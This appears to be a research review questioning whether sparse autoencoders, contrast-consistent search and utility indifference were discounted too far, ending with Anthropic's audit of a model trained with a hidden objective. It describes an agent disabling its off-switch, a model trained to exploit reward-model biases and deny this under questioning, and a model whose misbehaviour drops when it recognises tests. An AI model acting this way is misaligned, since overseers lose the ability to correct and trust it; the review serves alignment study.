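# Were once-praised alignment results discounted too far?

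## Three alignment results that were praised and then discounted

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. Researchers often have to judge a method long before anyone can try it on the systems that worry them most, and their judgements sometimes change sharply. Three examples are sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading the internal workings of language models; contrast-consistent search, a method for finding what a language model internally represents as true; and utility indifference, a proposal for making an AI agent neutral about its own shutdown. All three raised hopes, met serious criticism, and now have a reputation for having failed.

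Discounting here means that researchers come to think less of a result after criticism, failed tests or second thoughts. Much of it is how a field learns. Overshoot is discounting that goes further than the critical evidence supports, such as dismissing a whole idea because one use of it failed.

Discounting a result too late or too far does harm, because researchers rely on these judgments when they decide what to fund, teach and abandon. Google DeepMind's interpretability team discounted sparse autoencoders too late. It spent much of 2024 on them, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) it looked back on "significant tactical errors" and on progress much slower than it could have been. By contrast, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso reports in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that colleagues now tell him the method doesn't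 work and hint that he should do something else, which he calls "an overcorrection".

### Reading a model from the inside

Two of the three results concern activations, the lists of numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. A language model turns each piece of text into such a list, then transforms the list layer by layer to predict what comes next. A list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and researchers have found that many properties of a text correspond roughly to directions in that space.

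The simplest way to exploit this is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a property of the input or of the model's state. Suppose the property is whether a user's request is harmful. A researcher collects requests, labels each one, records the activations φ(x) that each request x produces, and fits a list of weights θ and a constant b so that

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

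comes out near 1 for harmful requests and near 0 for harmless ones. The function σ merely squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Probes are cheap, and so they often serve as the baseline, the simpler or cheaper method against which a new method is compared. A good score means little until one knows what the baseline scored.

To use a probe, someone has to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which two teams introduced in 2023, were meant to avoid this. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each item, called a feature, matches a concept a person can name. The DeepMind team thought SAEs might lead to a readable version of any activation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, briefly released a version of Claude that talked constantly about the Golden Gate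 because researchers had amplified its "Golden Gate" feature. In May 2024, *EIS XIII* (2024) objected that Anthropic was showing hand-picked examples and had yet to establish that SAEs could compete with other tools on practical debugging tasks. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent, and that the team was moving its effort elsewhere. The debate continues. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported that random baselines stay competitive with fully trained SAEs on four standard measures.

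*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for the truth in a model's activations without using labels. Burns and colleagues worried that a model trained to imitate people will repeat their mistakes, and that a model trained on human ratings may produce errors the raters can't spot. CCS writes each yes-no question twice, once with each answer, and trains a probe to give consistent and confident outputs for the two versions. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, it reached 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers scored 62.8%, or 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards one answer or the other, and a probe trained with labels scored 83.7%. The paper's headline gain of 4 points is measured against the stronger, corrected baseline. In a companion post on the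 paper's place in alignment research, Burns hoped that such methods might one day recover the beliefs of models that know more than any human. A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) concluded that CCS and similar methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which may not be knowledge.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

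Utility indifference belongs to an older and more theoretical line of work, which models an AI system as an agent with a utility function. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and a higher number means an outcome the agent ranks higher. Since an agent seldom knows which outcome will follow, it compares actions by their expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. For an action a and possible outcomes o,

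E[U ; a] = Σ p(o ; a) · U(a, o),

where p(o ; a) is the probability of o given a. An agent of this kind picks the action with the largest total.

Maximizing expected utility is enough to give an agent a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose an agent gets 100 for finishing its task and 0 if its operators switch it off first, which has a 30% chance of happening. If it leaves the off-switch alone, its expected utility is 0.7 × 100 = 70. If it can disable the switch and lose only 5 by doing so, it is sure of getting 95, so it disables the switch. The agent doesn't need a built-in desire to survive, and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal that shutdown would interrupt.

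Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection, and observed that a capable AI would take control of the detonator or the person. He proposed adjusting the agent's utilities so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing its own destruction. In the example above, the agent would get the equivalent of 100 whether or not the operators pressed the switch, so disabling the switch would only lose it 5. The method is appealing because the designers need not understand the rest of the agent's goals. Armstrong warned, however, that a self-improving AI might undermine the arrangement. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analysed a version of the technique and found that it failed. Among other defects, the agent would not give up even a small amount of utility to ensure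 that the new systems it builds also obey a shutdown command.

Armstrong co-wrote that paper with three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. MIRI's October 2014 announcement, *New paper: "Corrigibility"*, described the problem as "wide-open". SAEs and CCS won wide praise, which faded after other researchers tested them. Utility indifference was a candidate solution that never won much praise, and its best-known paper itself reported the failure. If anyone discounted it too far, it was later readers, who may have concluded from the failure of one formula in a small model that every scheme of the same kind would fail.

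The evidence also differs in kind. The case against SAEs consists mostly of experiments on particular models and tasks, so a better SAE could in principle reverse it. Soares and colleagues proved theorems, which later experiments cannot overturn but which hold only under the definitions they assumed. Farquhar and colleagues offered both proofs and experiments, which do not establish quite the same thing.

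### What a criticism touches

The CCS result has four parts that can be judged separately. The first is the headline claim, meaning the strongest thing a result was taken to show, which here is that one can find out what a language model knows without using labels. The second is the tool, a particular training objective for a particular kind of probe. The tool is based on the third part, the idea that truth obeys logical rules which few other features obey, so that one might search for it by those rules. The fourth is the problem statement the idea addresses, which is how to get true answers from a system whose answers people can't check.

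The headline claim can differ from what the authors wrote. Burns and colleagues called their work an initial step, and Burns's post listed things the paper did not show, including that the method could separate what a model believes from what a human would say. Some of the larger claim came from readers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues explained their critique on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. The moderator who promoted their post recalled people frequently naming CCS among the field's biggest recent advances, and knew of dozens who had wanted to start work on it.

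In that same post, the critics assessed CCS separately from the broader idea behind it. Five of the paper's six authors were polled, and they gave a probability above 95% that CCS was unlikely to directly help alignment strategies. For the wider class of unsupervised methods based on consistency, the figure was 70%. That's still pessimistic, but anyone who heard only that CCS had been a mistake would miss the difference. The critics did not dispute the problem CCS was meant to solve. Farquhar and colleagues plainly thought it important, since they had tried to build a deception detector on top of CCS before they turned against it.

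A similar separation is possible for SAEs. Peng, Movva and colleagues (*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, 2026) argue that the negative results concern acting on concepts researchers already have in mind, and that SAEs remain especially powerful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. With utility indifference, the formula failed, but other people went on to propose solutions to the shutdown problem, which Soares and colleagues had stated with unusual precision.

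Separating claims this way is risky because it can be used to defend any result. A defender can promote the bold claim and retreat to the modest one when criticized, and *EIS XIII* accused Anthropic of nearly that. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind report, made a related point in an exchange with Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher. Nanda wrote that the original hopes for SAEs were to discover unknown concepts, represent them crisply and ideally break a model's activations down completely. Discovery still looked promising to him, but it was a weaker claim on its own. If people invested in SAEs because they hoped for the complete decomposition, they were right to lower their estimate even if discovery works well.

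A tool can fail because of a bug or poor settings, which doesn't count against the idea behind it, or because of a flaw in the idea itself. Farquhar and colleagues suspect a flaw in the idea, because a capable model can simulate other characters, and whatever consistency rules hold for the model's own knowledge probably hold for a simulated character's knowledge too. If they are right, a cleverer objective of the same type will have the same problem.

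### Three questions for each case

To judge whether a result was discounted fairly or too far, we need to know exactly what the critics showed, what people then concluded, and which parts of the idea later work relied on.

Researchers can agree on an experiment's results and still disagree about what it tested. Smith and colleagues expected a probe that uses only a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it did worse. Marks replied that this might happen even if the SAE had decomposed the activations perfectly. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few human-readable concepts, which is a question about interpretability in general. Nanda answered that probing was only one of several failed applications that changed his mind, and that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs.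 Marks seems right about the logic of this one experiment, but his point does little to answer Nanda's other reasons, which included missing features and a shortage of convincing successes.

Deciding to stop working on a method is different from believing it is worthless. The DeepMind team said it moved on because SAEs didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment, and Smith and colleagues said they did not think SAEs were useless. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) also found that SAEs had no consistent advantage over simple baselines, but said they could not rule out the method's utility on other tasks. The leading critics therefore mostly kept within their evidence. Any excessive discounting would have to be found among people who heard the verdict second-hand, and there is much less evidence about what they concluded. Garriga-Alonso's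 complaint rests on conversations, which are a poor sample of the field's views.

Citation counts aren't enough to answer the last question, because researchers often cite failed methods as warnings. A shared aim isn't enough either. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025), which Burns co-wrote, drew skills out of language models without human labels. This shows that the goal outlived CCS, but not that the new algorithm draws on CCS. Testing that would mean checking whether the later method still works without the earlier idea.

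## Sparse autoencoders and the evidence against them

A neuron is one entry in a model's list of activations, and the obvious way to read a language model is to work out what each neuron responds to. That mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A model needs many more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction in activation space instead of a neuron of its own, and every neuron then takes part in many directions. On this picture an activation x with n entries is a sum

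x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where the f's are the concept directions, m is much larger than n, and almost all of the amounts a are zero for any given piece of text. The zeros matter. In n dimensions at most n directions can sit at right angles to one another, so concepts that occur together interfere, and the scheme only works if few of them occur at once.

If the hypothesis is right, it should be possible to recover the directions from the activations alone, which is what sparse autoencoders attempt.

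### Training and labelling the features

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list z with one number per feature, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z gives the amount of that feature in the text. The dictionary is large. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google whose activations have 2,304 entries, a typical SAE has 73,728 features. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants b to minimise, on average over many activations,

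L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the entries of z, which penalizes using many features. Newer designs enforce sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries of z, and a JumpReLU SAE sets any entry below a learned threshold to zero.

A toy case with two neurons and three concepts shows what the objective does. French has the direction (1, 0), law (−0.5, 0.87) and sport (−0.5, −0.87), all 120 degrees apart. At strength 2, a French text gives the activations (2, 0), a legal text (−1, 1.73) and a sports report (−1, −1.73). The first neuron is −1 for both law and sport, so its value alone can't distinguish them. Suppose the SAE has found the three directions and uses them in both encoder and decoder, with b set to zero. For the French text, the encoder multiplies (2, 0) by each direction and gets 2,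 −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into z = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns (2, 0) exactly, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.2. The list z = (3, 1, 1) would also give (2, 0), since equal amounts of the three directions cancel out, but its loss is 0.5, so training favours the list that uses one feature.

A French legal text with both strengths at 2 is harder to reconstruct. Its activations are (1, 1.73), and the encoder gives z = (1, 1, 0), which has the right concepts at half their strength. The squared error is 1. Superposition works only if this kind of interference between concepts is rare.

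Training doesn't label the features it produces, so researchers collect the passages on which a feature's value is highest and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. A second model then reads the description and predicts which of a set of new passages will activate the feature. The accuracy of its predictions is the feature's interpretability score. The procedure takes little enough compute to run on thousands of features, but it makes mistakes. Kantamneni et al. found a feature that identified things connected with Italy almost perfectly but had been automatically labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a subtler failure. If a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, and activates on about one word in ten thousand, a random sample of test passages will probably mention neither, so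 the test can't reveal that the feature mixes two concepts.

Once a feature has a label, a researcher can detect the concept by reading the feature's value in z, or steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations as it generates text.

### What researchers hoped for

In the 2023 papers, researchers found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology in small models. By 2024, researchers had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The boldest hope was that the features were the model's own concepts, a canonical list that one could read off. There was no independent list to check them against, so researchers compared SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, and designs improved steadily on that measure. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later wrote that perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful,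 but that nobody knew how useful an SAE would be if its error were lower but not zero.

By early 2025 several groups had turned to testing whether SAEs did better than simpler methods on tasks that might matter to someone with no interest in interpretability.

### Harmful intent under unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues chose detecting harmful requests as their task. Their training data combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions, and they wrapped some of the harmful ones in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into complying. They also added harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used prompts from other sources, two jailbreaks absent from training, and two new kinds of harmless prompts that look harmful. They ran all 4,046 training examples and 3,850 final test examples through the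 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2.

The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Probes that used about twenty features fitted it and did well on new examples of the same kind. But they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the only test where the team had expected SAEs to win. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

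The team offered several explanations but could not decide between them. Harmful intent may be too vague to be a combination of a few clean concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Or the SAEs may lack some of the directions that matter. A side experiment supports the second explanation. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original x scored 0.002 lower in AUC on familiar test data and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. A perfect SAE would cause no drop, so at least part of the failure comes from the SAEs.

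Smith and colleagues called these results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Other groups' failures at probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) also influenced their decision. They announced that they were deprioritising fundamental SAE research "for the moment" but would keep SAEs in their toolkit. They said they might return to the research if they saw an especially promising direction or real progress on the known flaws. The title of their post mentions the negative results and the deprioritising but leaves out these qualifications. Later papers summarised the post even more briefly. In a table of documented limitations, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* lists it among the evidence that SAEs "underperform on downstream tasks". That is accurate for the task the team ran, but the general wording also covers many tasks that nobody has tried.

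### Probing on 113 datasets

Because one task is a small sample, Kantamneni et al. collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each dataset, they trained probes on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes, and compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations.

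Kantamneni et al. imitated how a practitioner would choose a method. On each dataset, they picked the best of the standard methods using validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the pool and chose again. If SAEs are useful, the second score should be higher on average. With plenty of clean data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. They had expected this, since an SAE loses some information and a good probe with enough data works well without one. They therefore made the task harder in four ways, by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class rare, flipping some of the training labels, and changing the kind of text between training and testing. SAEs gave no average advantage in any of the four.

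A feature can be narrower than its label suggests. One feature, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, detected them in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the same sentences, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature depended on the English words.

Kantamneni et al. also explain why an earlier experiment at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAEs. That experiment used a single dataset and combined feature values from every word of the prompt, whereas most probes use only the last word. When Kantamneni et al. did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they included a baseline that could also use every word. Each apparent win for SAEs shrank once the researchers put comparable effort into the baselines. Eight successive SAE designs, from 2023 to the end of 2024, also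 showed no statistically significant improvement on these tasks.

They described the work as "a single rigorously evaluated datapoint", not "a wholesale critique of the SAE paradigm", and granted that even a list of the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* cites their study, along with two others, as showing that SAEs "fail to generalize across tasks, settings, and perturbations". Their study tested generalisation to a changed kind of text on eight datasets, but its broad finding was that SAE probes add little to a toolkit that already contains good probes.

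### Steering and the trouble with labels

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Gemma 2. They took the concept descriptions from the automatic labels of existing SAE features, and had a language model write texts that did or did not contain each concept. For steering, a language model judged whether the steered answer included the concept, still followed the user's instruction and read fluently. Each got 0, 1 or 2, and the overall score was the harmonic mean, which is low if any one of the three is low. A selection of the average results:

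| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, about the simplest method available, takes the average activations of texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as the direction. It beat SAEs at both detection and steering. For steering, though, prompting the model to mention the concept worked far better than any method that edits activations in a fixed direction. The linear probe that did so well at detection steered worse than the SAE.

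The last two rows show that most of the detection gap came from bad labels. An SAE feature chosen by its label detected its concept poorly, with an AUC of 0.695. When Wu and colleagues instead used the other methods' training examples to pick the best-fitting feature, the AUC rose to 0.917. The dictionary therefore often contained a decent feature under another name, though even then the SAE only matched a method that counts words. Wu and colleagues wrote that the poor performance was "at least partially a reflection of the limitations of auto-interpretability" and wondered whether better labels would help, but people remember the subtitle, *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*.

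Better labels did help with steering, up to a point. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags that users attach to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They kept the best-fitting pairs of feature and tag, and filtered out features with little effect on the model's output. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, and equalled it on several sites, but prompting was still better. The comparison favours the SAEs somewhat, because the LoRA score is an average over AxBench's 500 concepts, while the SAE scores cover only concepts that were selected because some feature matched them. It shows that a dictionary contains good steering directions for some concepts, but not that it contains one for any concept a user might want. Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a partial rebuttal, and regard steering with features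 as "controlled damage" to a model, more useful in research than in products.

Much of the appeal of SAEs was that one could understand a feature and also act on it. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared their interpretability scores with their steering scores. The rank correlation was 0.30, which means that the SAE with more interpretable features was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. They then selected features by how much each one changed the model's predictions of the next word. This improved steering by about half over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation disappeared, so the more interpretable SAEs no longer tended to be better for steering.

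### Comparisons with random dictionaries

The studies so far tested whether SAEs are useful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the right features at all, which required data whose true features were known. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones. They counted a true feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

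In the more realistic version, where some features occur much more often than others, the SAEs explained 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. Quoting only the 9% figure therefore leaves out the design that did best. Even so, the results show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well using mostly wrong directions, which undermines the measure the field had been using to track its progress.

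Korznikov and colleagues then tested SAEs on real language models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose training was restricted. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values while the rest of the SAE trained. In another, the encoder stayed random. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The best restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing what else it says about Paris.

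Training does achieve something, although several standard scores barely reflect it. In the paper's appendix, which repeats the comparisons with three random starts each, fully trained SAEs reconstruct significantly better in all 30 comparisons, detect concepts better in 21 and edit facts better in 20. The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 at right angles to it, and training can point that component anywhere. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the score for detection with a single feature from 0.66 to 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. The score for editing facts fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

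Korznikov and colleagues concluded something close to this. They described their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and offered the handicapped versions as a minimum standard for new designs to beat. Someone who reports that SAEs are no better than random is treating a finding about evaluation methods as a finding about SAEs.

### Unreliable benchmarks and unstable features

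If the standard scores barely reflect training, they may also be a poor guide to which SAE is better. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the most widely used collection of SAE tests. Two of its scores are badly flawed. Both measure how deleting features affects a probe, and at some settings both get worse as an SAE trains. On artificial data with known features, one of them got worse as true quality improved at some settings. Other scores were too noisy for how people use them. When Chanin trained four slight variations of one design from three random starts each, a different variation came out best for each start on many of the scores, so the result of a single such comparison would be due to chance.

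The audit also applies to the critics' evidence. Chanin estimates that 0.035 is the smallest difference that one run of SAEBench's original single-feature detection test can reliably show. That estimate is for the same layer of the same model that Korznikov and colleagues used for their main results. Their gap between trained and handicapped SAEs on that test was 0.03. Because the test is so imprecise, a near-tie is weak evidence that the two are equally good. However, the most reliable score in the audit was the one built on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni et al., so the strongest negative result on detection rests on the best test available.

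Zhang and Wang raise a different complaint, that average interpretability scores usually give every feature equal weight even though a few features account for a disproportionate share of the activity. Across the SAEs they examined, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, supplied a median of 7.8% of the total feature activity on each input, and in some SAEs more than 30%. The features that contributed most were systematically harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. An SAE can therefore have a good average score even though the features that matter most in any explanation are the least clear. Smith and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in 2025 and recommended weighting each feature's score by how often it is active.

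Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and the same text, changing only the random initialization. In one case, with about 131,000 features on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, only 30% of the features appeared in both SAEs. This is hard to reconcile with the hope of a canonical list of features, because if the features were simply the model's own concepts, a second run should find most of them again. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". That conclusion falls short of the boldest hope of 2023 but still supports using SAEs as a tool.

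Later work makes the disagreement look less damaging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a fresh run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and to predict the next word. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. They were not just noise, because groups of them covered the same small region of activation space from run to run, though each SAE divided that region up differently. The 30% figure is still a reason for caution about treating a single feature as a fact about the model, but it mainly concerns the features that contribute least to reconstruction and prediction.

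### Known concepts and unknown ones

The DeepMind team has since described where it still finds SAEs useful. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, no longer expected interpretability to reverse-engineer models completely and saw it as one useful tool among many. Wiblin's summary describes SAEs as the field's biggest bet and as falling short of initial expectations, but also lists where they excel. In December 2025 the team called them "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery". SAEs had helped to reveal that models keep track of which people and things they know facts about, that they plan ahead, and, in one experiment, that a model had a hidden goal. The team advised researchers who already know what they want to study to build a dataset for it instead.

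Their example of the second situation comes from Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model had become so good at recognising tests that its measured rate of misbehaviour dropped to zero. When researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

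The distinction fits the evidence well. The tests on harmful intent, the 113 classification datasets and the 500 AxBench concepts all start from a concept that somebody has already named, and all except the test of the plain SAE feature in AxBench use examples of it. Under those conditions the case against SAEs is strong. Different teams using different data found that the better method was usually an older one that needs less compute. Better labels narrow the gap in steering without closing it. The evidence comes mostly from publicly released SAEs on models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, so better SAEs or larger models could change the results, but the lack of measurable progress across eight SAE designs is a reason not to count on that.

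There is much less evidence about unnamed concepts, and most of it is a by-product of other work. While preparing their harmful-intent data, Smith and colleagues checked which SAE features best separated the two classes and found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar unintended cues, which also improved the data for the linear probe that later beat the SAEs, and they doubted they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. In a dataset of human and machine-written text, an SAE feature for punctuation led Kantamneni et al. to notice that the machine-written passages more often ended in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million words and word-pieces of other text, saw that it responded most to punctuation, and reached the same conclusion without an SAE. They noted, however, that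 a probe gives one direction and so shows only the most prominent pattern, while an SAE can separate several. None of these studies tested how often an SAE helps investigators find an unknown problem in a model.

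## What sparse autoencoders contributed to audits for hidden objectives

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has objectives its developers did not intend. It differs from the tasks on which SAEs lost to simpler methods because auditors start without a concept to look for. They have a model that seems to behave well, and they want to know why it behaves as it does. If SAEs are good at finding things nobody had thought of, that advantage should appear in audits.

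Anthropic published the best-known test, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in March 2025. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams of researchers who knew nothing about its training to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and one researcher with an SAE needed only ninety minutes. Marks and colleagues later found that a much simpler tool could have done the same job, so the result is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first appears.

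### A model trained to please its graders

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model, the reward model, learns to imitate human judgements of answers, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot that had learned about these mistakes might aim to exploit them by giving answers that score well but that its users would not want. Marks and colleagues call this objective reward-model sycophancy.

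To create it, the researchers invented 52 biases of reward models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, preferring an unidiomatic way of naming variables in Python, and penalising advice to see a doctor. A language model then wrote paper abstracts, company memos, food blogs and other documents that treated the biases as established fact and cited a fictitious study from the University of Oxford. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku further on these documents. At this stage the model had information about the biases but exploited them no more than before.

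Next they trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 biases, using example answers and then reinforcement learning. The model also began to show the other five, which were held out as a test, much more often. This suggests that it had learned more than 47 separate habits. It also adapted to new biases described in a prompt. Given several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, it would sometimes add an unnecessary code block when answering a question about a different article. Articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers, had less effect. When the researchers left out the invented documents but kept the rest of the training, the model showed much less of this behaviour.

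The claim that the model had an objective is based on these tests. Marks and colleagues use "objective" to mean any goal that a model behaves as though it were pursuing across a wide range of settings, including settings it was not trained on.

At first the model sometimes admitted what it was doing, which would have made the audit easy. The researchers therefore included, among the 47 trained biases, one in which reward models give extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour. They also added hostile questioning to the reinforcement learning, so that the model learned to keep denying its objective under pressure.

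### Four teams with different access

Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The largest sample contained 4.5 million sequences of text, of which 0.01% were the invented documents. They also received about 70,000 example conversations and about 10,000 high-scoring reinforcement learning episodes. One of these three teams agreed not to use SAEs. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send the model messages and read its replies.

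To win, a team had to explain that the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself exploited known reward-model biases. The team also had to list more than 90% of those biases. Marks and colleagues timed each team until it discovered that the model had information about the biases, because the rest was easy after that.

| Team | Access | Route to the discovery | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours |
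|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | SAE features and pre-filled answers | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Pre-filled answers, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | None | 14+ | 70+ |

The 1.5 hours in the first row is the best result among the SAE users, picked out afterwards. Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team. On the first morning, a member in New York won by finding the invented documents before most of the Californian members had woken up, and the organisers split the team so that the others could go on playing. The remaining SAE users spent three times as many researcher-hours as the team without SAEs. With only four teams, of different sizes and backgrounds, neither Team 1's fast time nor the others' slower ones prove much about SAEs, and Marks and colleagues decline to rank the techniques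 on this evidence.

Access to training data made a more visible difference. Every team that had it won, while Team 4, which didn't, identified fewer than 15% of the model's sycophantic behaviours. Team 4 also lacked the model's weights, but Team 3 won without using the weights it had, by questioning the model and searching the data.

### How the teams got from features to the objective

The instructions told the teams to look for "potentially concerning" behaviour. Team 1's auditor turned this into a prompt, "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors," and ran it through the model. The auditor then used the SAE to list the features active at the closing full stop, ordered by strength, and went down the list, reading the passages of training data on which each feature was most active. After almost 200 features, the auditor reached one whose passages were all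 about biases in reward models. Those passages were the invented documents, and reading them revealed the objective.

The full stop was an unlucky choice, since the feature ranked much higher in the list at the word "behaviors". More importantly, the SAE linked a sentence to a set of training passages through the model's activations. Those passages contained the answer in plain English, so the auditor didn't have to work out the feature's role in the model's computation.

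Team 2 took more steps. Its members chatted with the model, listed its oddities, and found a feature that was active when the model showed one of them, such as adding a film recommendation to the end of an unrelated answer. They then looked at features with similar directions. One of these responded to text in brackets, and the passages that activated it included training conversations in which the organisers had accidentally left tags marking a hidden scratchpad. Only 44 of about 70,000 conversations had the tags. The team pre-filled the start of the model's answer with such a tag, a technique that often reveals things a model would otherwise not disclose, and collected more odd behaviours. Finally, they wrote a prompt listing the behaviours they had found, and the eighth most active feature on that prompt was a reward-model-bias feature.

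Team 3 also pre-filled answers. It started the model's reply with a scratchpad tag it had made up and the words "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention", then sampled hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when it succeeded by searching for Carlos Mendoza, a made-up name it had noticed in one of the reinforcement-learning episodes. The name also appeared in an invented document, apparently because the language model that wrote the documents tended to reuse it. That shortcut would not exist in a real audit, but the team was minutes from succeeding without it.

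### What a search or a question would have found

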